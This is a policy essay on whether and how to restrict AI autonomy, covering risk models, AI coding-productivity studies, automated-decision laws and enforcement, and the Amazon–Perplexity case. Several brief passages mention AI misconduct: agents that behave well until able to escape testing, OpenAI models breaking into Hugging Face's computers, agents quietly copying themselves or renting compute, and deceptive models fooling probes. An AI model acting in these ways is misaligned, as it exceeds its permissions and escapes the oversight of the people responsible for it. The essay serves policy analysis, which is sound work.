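If there is a limit to how much people can benefit from consumption, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, but longer lives justify a much larger one. In Jones's model, halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and the extra century can compensate for a chance of losing the years people already have.

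Giving more weight to the future widens this contrast. In the version with infinite consumption and γ at 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if the AI does not extend lives, because people have a more valuable future to lose. If the AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from about 30% to 91%.

That last figure is hard to accept. Jones reaches it by adding up the benefits to everyone who lives, so a small chance of a very long future with many long-lived people can outweigh near-certain extinction. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people think the risk of extinction is worse, and they would choose lower cut-offs.

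Jones compares using powerful AI with not using it, but a restriction on autonomy would still leave people with advisory systems, so the relevant benefit is only what autonomy adds. If advisory systems could help scientists find most of the same cures, autonomy would mainly add growth, and a cautious society should accept a risk of a few percent at most. If halving the death rate required autonomous agents, the same society might accept a risk of more than 25%. Whether medical progress needs autonomy could therefore matter more than how fast the economy would grow with agents.

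### Adopting a technology slowly

A government could also let agents spread gradually and watch for problems. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, worked out how slow that spread should be.

In their model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may later turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some industries that have switched will be unable to switch back. The damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become by then. An industry should switch when

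yearly gain from switching > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck

In the main example, the technology has a 20% chance of being the disastrous kind. If it is, there is a 5% chance that the disaster arrives in a given year and a 50% chance that the industry cannot switch back. The product of these probabilities is 0.5%, so an industry should switch to the technology only if being stuck with it would cost less than 200 times the yearly gain.

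Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. With these numbers, μ falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 such years, and the industry can then accept a loss of up to about 475 times the yearly gain. The new technology also gets further ahead of the old one, so more industries switch. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage would be one to five times an industry's output. If output grows by 2% a year with the old technology and 2.6% with the new one, every industry should have switched after about 40 years.

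If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, adopting it should take almost 60 years. People should wait longer for a more capable technology because it does more damage if it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future a larger part of the total benefit, so a few years of delay matter less. But if the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

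Acemoglu and Lensman caution that their inputs are very uncertain, and the numbers are best read as an illustration. Their example does not work for Sytsma's Agent World, where median growth is 4.6%, because their model requires growth to stay below the rate at which people discount the future, which they set at 4%.

They also assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed however many industries adopt the technology. If people learn mainly from using it, they learn less by waiting, and a few trials would be better than a general delay. But if agents behave well until they are capable enough to escape, as in Cohen's argument about testing, 20 years without incident are much weaker evidence of safety than the model implies, and adoption should be slower still.

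The paper's comparison of industries is its strongest part for policy. A company bears only some of the damage it causes, so it adopts the technology too early. The companies that could do the most damage may also adopt it first. Spreading disinformation, for example, might be profitable for a social media platform and disastrous for democracy. A uniform tax would slow adoption but could not change this order. A separate tax for each industry could, but a regulator would need to know a lot about each one. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a simpler rule can also improve on having no regulation. It lets industries with low potential damage adopt freely and makes the others wait until a set date. This resembles graded limits, applied to whole industries instead of single actions.

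### What programmers have produced with AI

Software is the best place to look for actual gains, because programmers use agents far more than anyone else. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a business-software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) merged into the company's software.

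The company reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The pull requests were also larger than before, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

AI may not account for all of this. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of developers whose use of it did not change in the same months. They attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI. The rest came in early 2026 and affected everyone at once. Better models and automated code review could explain it, but so could changes unrelated to AI. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. In code repositories that the company had started before 2022, the increase was small and could have been due to chance.

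The company had bought its tools without a spending limit and encouraged people to experiment, so most companies should probably expect less. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026.

The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them rose by only half. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and human reviewers left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. To review 89% of pull requests at the new volume, people would have had to review about 31% more than they did, which gives some idea of what a rule requiring human review might cost such a company.

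The share of its changes that the company reversed did not rise, which suggests that quality did not collapse. But this measure would miss many security flaws, as well as code that will be hard to maintain in five years.

Counting pull requests can also overstate the gain in finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Developers who had adopted every kind of tool wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes), but published only 1.3 times as many releases.

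The gain shrank further when the software reached users. More new apps appeared in three of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps during the first three months did not rise in any of the four. Many of the extra apps had hardly any users, perhaps because they were poor or because people had not found them yet. The data do not cover software that companies build for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

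Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to weak links. AI writes code quickly, but people still have to review it, combine it and decide what to release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. If a release depends equally on AI-written code and human effort, this means that, with human effort unchanged, doubling the code raises output by 21% and even an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%.

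This is much closer to Tool World than to Sytsma's Agent World, where agents replace people perfectly and the elasticity is infinite. Sytsma notes that existing studies find AI and human workers to be complements, and that growth would be much slower if this remained true.

But supporters of autonomy can use the same evidence. If human review limits output, the largest gains will come from no longer needing it, and a law requiring it would make the bottleneck permanent. The company that He and colleagues studied has already moved toward less review. Modest gains in 2026 also don't rule out large ones later. In *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (2025), Sytsma suggests that AI may follow electricity and the internet, which took time to affect the whole economy.

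### How much of the value needs autonomy

The GitHub data also allow a rough estimate of what autonomy itself has added. Demirer and colleagues distinguish three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types. Interactive agents write and edit code while the developer works with them. Autonomous agents take a task and work alone until they finish it.

| Tools adopted | Increase in commits | Increase in releases |
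|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | About 40% | About 10% |
| Autocomplete and interactive agents | About 140% | About 30% |
| All three | About 180% | About 30% |

The middle figure for releases combines separate estimates of 10% for autocomplete and 20% for interactive agents. These two account for nearly all of the increase, so autonomous agents seem to have added code but hardly any finished software. Autonomous agents were the newest of the three, and people still had to review their work, so this is weak evidence about what later agents could do. But it suggests that requiring a developer to work alongside the agent would have reduced software releases only slightly up to early 2026.

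In some fields, waiting for a person to act loses little of the value of an AI system's work, because that value lies in knowledge. A mathematician can read an AI system's proof, or run it through a proof checker, before anyone relies on it, and the theorem will still be true a week later. A doctor can order another test before acting on a suggested diagnosis. A laboratory can make a protein that an AI system has designed and test whether it works before anyone develops it into a medicine. In each case, the AI can do the difficult thinking without access to a bank account, a hospital's prescribing system or a laboratory robot.

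In Sytsma's model, an AI that spends a week on a proof without help counts as an agent, even if it works on an isolated computer and a person reads the result before using it. A rule that restricted only open deployment would allow such work. The economy would then combine Tool World's production, in which people do all the work, with Agent World's research.

Sytsma did not simulate this combination, but his research equation gives some idea of its potential. If AI researchers increased total research effort tenfold, technology would at first grow by 9% a year instead of 0.9%, even if no agents worked in factories or offices. Growth would then slow as ideas became harder to find.

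That is probably too optimistic, because research involves more than thinking. A long series of experiments slows down if a person has to approve each one. People also have to check the results and put them to use, and the software company's experience suggests that AI can quickly produce more than its reviewers can read. Checking is easiest where a machine can do it reliably, as with formal proofs. It is harder for a diagnosis, because the correct answer may not be clear for months, and for a new drug, which has to be tested in patients.

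These limits matter most for the medical benefits that justify the largest risks in Jones's model. An advisory system could propose a drug, but trials would take years whether a person or an agent ordered them. Autonomy could speed up the laboratory work before the trials, where thousands of small experiments depend on one another. A government could allow autonomous work in a sealed laboratory with a limited set of chemicals and still require people to decide what leaves it.

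Much other work has little value unless the AI acts. If the software in a driverless taxi could only give advice, someone would still have to drive. An agent that answers customers at night or adjusts a power grid within seconds would likewise need a person to act on its advice. Such jobs make up much of the economy, and the more of them agents can do well, the more output would be lost under a general ban on autonomous action. Many are narrow enough for a regulator to approve separately, as California did with driverless taxis, without allowing general-purpose agents to make long-term plans.

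## Laws that already limit automated decisions and AI agents

Legislatures began to restrict the use of software for decisions such as refusing a loan or dismissing a worker before companies sold AI agents. Their laws show how limits on autonomy can be written. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits automated decisions about individuals. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems in sensitive uses. California's No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947) limits automated discipline and dismissal.

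| | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Article 14 | California SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct covered | Decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person | Design of AI systems for high-risk uses, such as employment, credit and law enforcement | Disciplining or dismissing employees |
| Trigger | Relying "solely" on automated processing | The system counts as high-risk under the Act | Relying "solely" on a system (forbidden) or "primarily" (requires review) |
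| Human role | Often, a person must step in if the individual asks | People must be able to understand, override and stop the system | A person must corroborate the system's output |
| Penalty | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover | $500 per violation; the state can also seek punitive damages and legal fees |
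| Start date | May 2018 | December 2027 or August 2028 | July 2027 |

### Decisions based "solely" on software

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's recitals mention the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, divides the rule into three conditions: there is a decision about an individual, only software made it, and its effects are serious. Article 22 therefore does not cover a film recommendation, which has no serious effects, or a loan refusal by a clerk who read the applicant's file and could have decided otherwise.

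A company may make a fully automated decision about a person if the decision is necessary for a contract with them, if EU or national law authorises it, or if they have explicitly consented. Where the company relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Many people will therefore deal with a human only if they ask to after the software has decided.

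The word "solely" also gives companies a way to try to evade Article 22. Suppose a bank's software rejects 600 loan applications a day, and the bank pays a clerk to confirm each rejection. The clerk spends ten seconds on each, or 100 minutes a day. The bank could argue that Article 22 does not apply because a person took part in every decision, even though nobody considered whether any of the applicants deserved a loan.

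### A score that lenders follow

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a related way around the article in *OQ v Land Hessen*. A woman had been unable to get a loan after SCHUFA, a private German company that rates people's creditworthiness, gave a lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal which factors it had used and how much weight each carried, saying these were trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions about contracts.

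The German court that referred the case saw that this would leave her unable to get an explanation from either company. The lender had made the decision but did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but the GDPR did not require it to explain the logic if it had not made a decision.

The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", according to a passage quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports the court's concern that companies could otherwise circumvent Article 22 by treating the score as mere preparation. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the court also read the article as a prohibition in principle. A company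 therefore has to comply even if the person affected never invokes the right.

The ruling matters for proposals to confine AI to giving advice. SCHUFA's software is a tool by Karnofsky's definition, since it calculates a number and leaves others to act on it. But the court considered how people used the number and concluded that the software was in effect making the decision. A legislature could apply the same test to an AI adviser whose users carry out nearly everything it recommends.

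Whether a lender "draws strongly" on a score is a matter of degree, though. A lender that follows the score 99% of the time clearly does, but one that follows it 70% of the time and otherwise looks at income and savings is harder to classify. SCHUFA may not know which kind of lender it is supplying. The court's reasoning might also extend to a clerk who confirms whatever the bank's own software produces, but the case involved three parties, so the court did not have to settle that.

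### What counts as a real review

Europe's data protection authorities wrote in guidelines adopted in 2018 that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating" human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the software's result without influencing it does not count as human involvement.

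Courts can enforce this standard, as a Dutch case against Uber shows. The company had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud, and it argued that employees had reviewed the cases. A court in Amsterdam accepted this in 2021, but in 2023 the appeal court ruled for the drivers and found that the human involvement had been little more than symbolic. The appeal court wanted evidence about the review, and Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had.

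The UK wrote a similar idea into law in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. This is a better definition, but the Act also weakens the prohibition by allowing more automated decisions than before, provided that companies offer safeguards such as a chance to contest the result.

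None of these standards specifies how long a review should take or how many mistakes a reviewer should catch. That may be sensible, because simple cases need less time than complicated ones. But it also means a company often learns whether its reviews were good enough only after a dispute.

The EU may still change Article 22. The European Commission has proposed a GDPR reform that would move the article away from "a prohibition with limited exceptions", according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that opposes the change. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a compromise draft among the member states later dropped this change. The member states agreed on a negotiating position for the whole package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance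 on Digital Omnibus*), so the existing text applies for now.

### California's second trigger

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, having vetoed a different version the year before. The law bans employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people, and no other American state has such a ban (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). The state's labour federation sponsored the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and possible penalties (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026).

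The Act defines automated decision systems broadly, as AI or statistical models that produce a simple output, such as a score or recommendation, which assists or replaces human judgement and materially affects people. Under the statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must have a person corroborate the decision. If that person cannot corroborate it, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output.

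The employee must receive a written notice with the decision. The notice must disclose that the employer relied primarily on the system, confirm that a person corroborated the output, and name a human contact. The employee can also ask for a description of their own data that the system used.

The second trigger improves on Article 22's wording. An employer that adds a clerk to press "confirm" might no longer be relying solely on the software, but would still be relying primarily on it, so the duty to corroborate would apply. However, the Act doesn't define "solely" or "primarily", and employers will have a reason to claim that the software was only one factor among several.

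Corroboration can also add little, because the reviewer may use the same data as the system. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a worker whose scanner recorded two idle hours a day. If the scanner was faulty, a reviewer who checks its log will find the same two hours and can truthfully report that the data support the recommendation. Talking to the worker's supervisor might reveal the fault. The Act lists supervisors' evaluations and witness interviews as evidence the reviewer may use, but requires neither.

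Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. In March 2026, it required a review whenever an employer used a system's output to "assist" a decision, according to the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 947* (2026). According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the June version still required the reviewer to conduct an independent investigation, which might have uncovered the broken scanner. That version also barred employers from using customer ratings as the only or main input to employment decisions, and entitled workers to a copy of the past 12 months of their data, whereas the final law entitles them only to a description.

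The legislature weakened enforcement as well. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that lawmakers removed workers' right to sue for damages. They also changed the bill so that the Labor Commissioner may enforce the law but no longer has to. A worker who suspects a violation now depends on the commissioner or a public prosecutor to take up the case.

The $500 penalty can be less than the cost of a careful review. If a manager's time costs $60 an hour, ten hours of interviews and checks cost $600, while two minutes with the scanner log cost $2. An employer that considered only the penalty would never choose the longer review. Punitive damages and legal fees are a stronger deterrent, but only if the state brings a case, and an employer that spent two minutes reviewing the log might still win.

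The most useful enforcement provision may be the one on proof. Once someone shows that an employer used a system to make a decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This is fair because the employer has the records. But the clause refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the duties concern discipline and termination. Earlier versions of the bill covered deactivation, and the word seems to have been left in by mistake. An employer might therefore argue that the burden of proof does not shift when it dismisses someone.

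### Oversight as a design requirement

Article 14 of the AI Act mainly concerns how high-risk systems are built, and it does not require a person to approve each decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely with a stop button or similar control. The measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, so the article sets a graded limit.

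The article also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but a supervisor who knows about the bias may still approve 600 rejections in a morning. Another article requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This helps, but a trained person with too little time will still miss things.

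Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. If each reviewer catches 20% of false matches, two working independently would together catch 36%, because the chance that both miss one is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. If the second reviewer just trusted the first, the figure would stay at 20%. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule if they consider two checks disproportionate for police, border control, migration or asylum, which are among the uses where a false match could do the most harm.

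Companies that violate Article 14 could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of global turnover, according to myctrl.tools' compliance guide *Art. 14 Human Oversight*. The EU postponed the article in July 2026, and it now takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The listed uses include employment, education, credit and critical infrastructure, and their original date was 2 August 2026, the National Law Review reports. The EU blamed the delay on late technical standards, without which the oversight rules are hard to apply, and on national authorities that were slow to set up the necessary bodies.

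### How often reviewers change the outcome

Nobody can yet measure the effects of SB 947 and Article 14 because neither has taken effect. There is little evidence about the effects of Article 22. The finding that banks almost always refused people with poor SCHUFA scores suggests that bank staff rarely overruled the score, but they may have been right to follow it.

From 2014, a Polish programme used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Job-centre staff could overrule the software, a power that many laws require, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group, found that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. This was only one programme, and it began before the GDPR applied.

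A reviewer who changes few decisions may still be catching the mistakes. Suppose software recommends 1,000 dismissals and the reviewer reverses ten. If ten of the recommendations were wrong, the reviewer may have caught every mistake. If 50 were wrong, at least 40 people lost their jobs unfairly. A regulator who sees only the ten reversals cannot tell these cases apart. Inserting recommendations with known errors and checking whether the reviewer catches them would distinguish the two. One proposal for financial companies would do this with agents' actions. SB 947 and Article 14 could both accommodate such a test, but neither requires it.

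Reviewers may also hesitate to disagree with an AI system if they expect to take the blame. In 2026 California's legislature passed a separate bill, AB 2575, to address this in healthcare. Tobey and colleagues explain that the bill would protect a worker's choice whether to override AI advice about a patient. It would also stop developers and the organisations using their systems from citing that choice as a defence if the advice caused harm. Without this limit on defences, a hospital could have a nurse review the advice mainly so that it had someone to blame. A hospital that remains liable has more reason to give the nurse enough time to review the advice properly.

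### Rules written for agents

China's 2026 rules apply specifically to AI agents and reserve decisions for the user. *China's Answer to AI Safety* (Ofonagoro, 2026) contrasts the wider policy they belong to with the American debate about slowing the most advanced AI. China is continuing to develop more capable systems while writing safety standards for agents and emphasising that people must be able to control them.

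Reserving decisions to the user avoids the word "solely", but someone must then define what counts as a decision. If giving an agent travel dates and a budget of $900 is enough, the agent can choose the airline, accept the fare rules and pay without asking again, and the rule restricts very little. If the traveller must also decide on the particular ticket, the rule excludes fully autonomous booking, but a traveller who approves the ticket without reading the fare rules would still satisfy it.

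The principle's effect will depend largely on how officials turn it into technical requirements. China has mandatory and recommended standards, and the recommended ones bind companies only if another rule or a contract refers to them. Officials could fairly easily check compliance with a mandatory requirement to show the price and refund terms before payment, but not with a requirement that the user "remain in control".

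In June 2026, US Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act. According to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026), the act would create a federal registry of trusted agents and require agents to operate like fiduciaries, whom the law obliges to act in another person's interest. Discussion drafts invite comments before a senator introduces a bill, so this one had no legal force.

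A duty of loyalty to the user would prohibit an agent from booking a worse hotel because the hotel pays the agent's developer a commission, even if the user had approved the booking. But the duty would not protect anyone else, such as employers flooded with job applications that agents send for their users.

The draft may expand what agents can do. Its full name includes "access" and "nondiscriminatory transfer", and Warner says consumers deserve a real choice in the marketplace. A law that made large platforms deal with any registered agent would reduce companies' power to refuse agents, as United Airlines has done. Warner's concern is whom agents serve, which is compatible with letting them act alone.

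### Decisions about people and the power to act

The GDPR, the AI Act's oversight rules and SB 947 apply to particular uses of a system, while the prohibition proposals concern what a system is able to do, so they cover different cases. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to SCHUFA's scoring formula, which Cohen would have no reason to ban because it has no goals and cannot take actions such as sending an email. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's computers acted without permission, but they fell outside Article 22 and SB 947 because they did not refuse anyone a loan or dismiss an employee. A long-term planner that designed drugs or traded shares could also fall outside both, however capable it became.

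Some general restrictions on agents would have the same weakness as the word "solely". If a statute forbade agents to act "without human approval", a company could satisfy it by hiring someone to approve everything. A cap on computing power or a ban on training long-term planners would avoid this problem, because neither would depend on whether a reviewer was paying attention.

Laws about decisions have a practical advantage because a rejected borrower or a dismissed worker knows what happened and has a reason to complain, which gives a court a specific decision to examine. OQ's request for her data eventually led to a ruling that affects credit scoring across the EU. An agent that quietly rents more computing power or copies itself to another machine may leave nobody with a decision to contest, so a regulator would have to find out some other way.

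## Whether a broad restriction could be enforced

To enforce a broad restriction on AI autonomy, a government would need a definition of autonomy that officials could apply, as well as ways to detect violations and stop agents that broke the rule. It would also have to deal with developers and users outside its jurisdiction.

### Fixing the line in advance

*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, a blog post by a technology lawyer, argues that a statute forbidding any AI that might cause human extinction would fail. If extinction defines the violation, nobody can prove a violation before extinction happens. The lawyer would instead prohibit features that make a catastrophe possible, such as a demonstrated ability to replicate or seize resources. Other laws already work this way. Under the GDPR, regulators can fine a company for poor security even if nobody has broken in.

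The lawyer's model is nuclear arms control, which relies on figures such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. The missile figures come from a voluntary arrangement among exporting countries rather than a treaty, and inspectors use the plutonium and uranium figures to judge how much missing material would be worrying. Officials can check all of these figures before anyone has built a bomb.

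Criminal courts manage with vaguer concepts, such as the difference between murder and manslaughter. The lawyer replies that society survives a wrong verdict, and that the threat of prison deters people from testing the boundary. A ban on AI would probably rely on fines, which a large company can treat as a business cost. Multinationals already avoid much of their tax while staying just within the law, and the lawyer fears that companies would approach an AI ban the same way.

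Precise numerical limits also have problems. One reader of the post proposed banning the training of any model with more than 10¹² parameters, more than 10²⁵ training operations, or an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The reader admitted that these limits might be too strict or too loose. GPT-4 scored about 86% on MMLU in 2023, so the MMLU limit would now cover many ordinary models. None of the three limits measures whether a system acts without a person's approval.

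Another reader, who works in Tokyo, defended vague rules. Japan's tax authority punishes companies that follow the letter of the law but violate its spirit, and it publishes answers to companies' questions as guidance. This seems to work because companies take the authority seriously. A new AI regulator would have to earn that reputation while the technology was changing quickly.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts its best-guess numbers in the treaty text. That is a reasonable way to start a negotiation, but officials would need the power to revise the numbers without renegotiating the whole treaty.

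### A dial for agency

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes measuring agency separately from intelligence, along three dimensions. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps its preferences across tasks. Independent operation is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of asking for clarification. Goal persistence is how hard it keeps trying after a setback.

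Suppose an agent is asked to book a flight that has sold out. If it has low persistence, it reports the problem and stops. A more persistent agent tries other airlines and nearby airports. A very persistent one might look for a way to get a seat the airline had reserved for someone else.

The measurement would take place inside the model. As a language model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. A linear probe is a simple formula that researchers train to read one property from those numbers. In 2024, researchers used probes to detect what a chatbot assumed about its user's age, gender, education and wealth, and to change those assumptions. Boddy and Joseph want to do the same for agency, with this adjustment:

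h ← h + α × v

Here h is the list of numbers at one layer of the model, v is the direction associated with a dimension such as persistence, and α is how far to push h in that direction. An operator would choose a target between −1 and 1, and software would adjust α until a second probe read the target value. Boddy and Joseph call these controls "agency sliders".

A regulator could then set different limits for different uses. Boddy and Joseph suggest that an agent in critical infrastructure might have low rigidity and independence but high persistence, so that it stays reliable, while a research assistant might have more independence. Insurers could charge more for agents with higher readings. For the most serious risks, the law could set a ceiling for all developers.

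There is no evidence yet that any of this works. Boddy and Joseph report no experiments and say the approach needs testing across different fields and types of agent. The earlier probes were easier to train because researchers can look up a user's age. A model's true persistence has no such record, so researchers would have to write scenarios that illustrate it. A probe trained on those scenarios might learn to recognise difficult tasks instead of persistence.

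The software might also change the probe's reading without changing the agent's behaviour. Researchers would need to show that an agent with a lower persistence score gives up sooner on tasks unlike those used to train the probe. They would also need to show that a score of 0.4 means the same thing in two companies' models. Boddy and Joseph argue that it would be harder for a deceptive model to fool a probe than to disguise its answers, which is plausible but untested.

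Even an accurate probe would measure only the model. A model with low persistence may stop after one failed search, but an ordinary program can restart it a thousand times with the same goal. A ceiling would therefore have to apply to the whole system, including software that others may write after the model has passed its test. For now, Osogami's proposal to count an agent's actions would be easier to apply. The probes might be useful sooner to insurers, who can work with a rough measure as long as it predicts claims.

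### What each company can see

Auto-GPT showed that a developer can add autonomy to a finished model with a small amount of code. Removing a human check can be even easier, since it may only require deleting the line that makes the program wait for a person's answer. Outside companies don't normally see that line, though each can observe other things.

| Where a rule could apply | What the company can observe | What it can miss |
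|---|---|---|
| Developer that runs the model | Requests to the model and its replies | What the customer's software does next; all use of published models on other computers |
| Cloud provider | Who rents how many chips, and for how long | Whether the chips run an agent, and whether anyone approves its actions |
| Payment company or tool provider | Each payment or use of the tool | Everything the agent does by other means |
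| Website | Visits, clicks and purchases | Whether a person or an agent is using the browser |

If a customer's software sends 200 requests in a minute, each depending on the result of the last action, the model's developer can reasonably guess that no person is reviewing the actions. But the customer could hide this by adding pauses, or by dividing the work between two developers' models so that neither developer sees the whole task.

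Cloud providers can notice a large training run more easily than they can notice a single agent. An agent takes little computing power to run compared with training its model, and from outside it may look like any other business program. A provider could inspect its customers' software, but those customers include hospitals and banks, which would object.

Payment companies can enforce a restriction most directly, because they can refuse any transaction that the user has not approved, as Mastercard's software was set up to do. A law could require this check for all purchases by agents. The check would not stop an agent from deleting files, sending threatening messages or breaking into another company's computers, since none of these requires a card payment.

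### Amazon and the shopping agent

Websites can try to keep agents out. Amazon has tried this with Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that shops for the user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it did not allow Perplexity's AI products to use its store. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to label Comet's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's allegation that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to get around the barrier.

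Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping on a person's behalf (Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025)). In March 2026, a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected there (Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026)). An appeals court paused the order before it took effect (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)).

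On 4 August the Ninth Circuit appeals court cancelled the order. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the decision depended on who was "accessing" Amazon's computers, because the federal anti-hacking law applies to a person who does so without authorisation. Comet runs on the user's own computer. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions about where to go next, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The judges concluded that the user was accessing Amazon and that the assistant was a tool.

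They also worried that a broader interpretation could turn ordinary users into criminals. But they wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and left open whether the answer would change if a company's own servers contacted the website. Ropes & Gray advises developers that how they build a product now has legal consequences. A company could therefore reduce its legal risk by running part of an agent on the customer's computer, without making the agent any less autonomous.

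The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The court had said that Amazon could still enforce its terms of service. The case went back to the lower court, and on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

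Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, an assistant made by Meta, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself while browsing. Muse's users nevertheless saw a message that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's conditions, so Amazon can evidently recognise some agents that do not identify themselves.

Recognising AI agents reliably is harder. Suppose a shop's website has a million visits a day, 1% of them by agents, and its software catches 90% of agents but mistakes 1% of people for agents. It would block 9,000 visits by agents and 9,900 by people. A shop that loses a sale with each mistake will probably make its software less strict.

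A law could require agents to identify themselves. Regulators could test commercial products for compliance, and a company like Perplexity would have much to lose by cheating. Someone running a private agent at home would be harder to catch. Websites already publish instructions on which pages bots should avoid, but bots can ignore them, as eMarketer's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* points out.

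Websites also have their own reasons for excluding agents. Perplexity says Amazon is trying to suppress a competitor that threatens Amazon's advertising and upselling. A retailer could block a rival's harmless shopping assistant and admit a more dangerous agent from a business partner. A government that relied on websites to enforce a safety rule would have to decide which agents they must refuse.

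### Models that nobody can recall

Open-weight models weaken all of these controls. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone with enough computing power can run the model, remove its safeguards and connect it to tools. The developer cannot take back the copies or see what users do with them.

By late 2026, the best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind the strongest American models. If a ban applied only to large American companies, many of their customers would probably switch to slightly outdated agents built on open-weight models rather than go without. If the companies stopped improving their models for two years while open-weight developers kept up their pace, the gap would close long before the ban ended.

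A pause by the leading AI developers could also slow those behind them to some extent, because they can learn from the leaders' methods and products. It would not remove the models that people had already downloaded.

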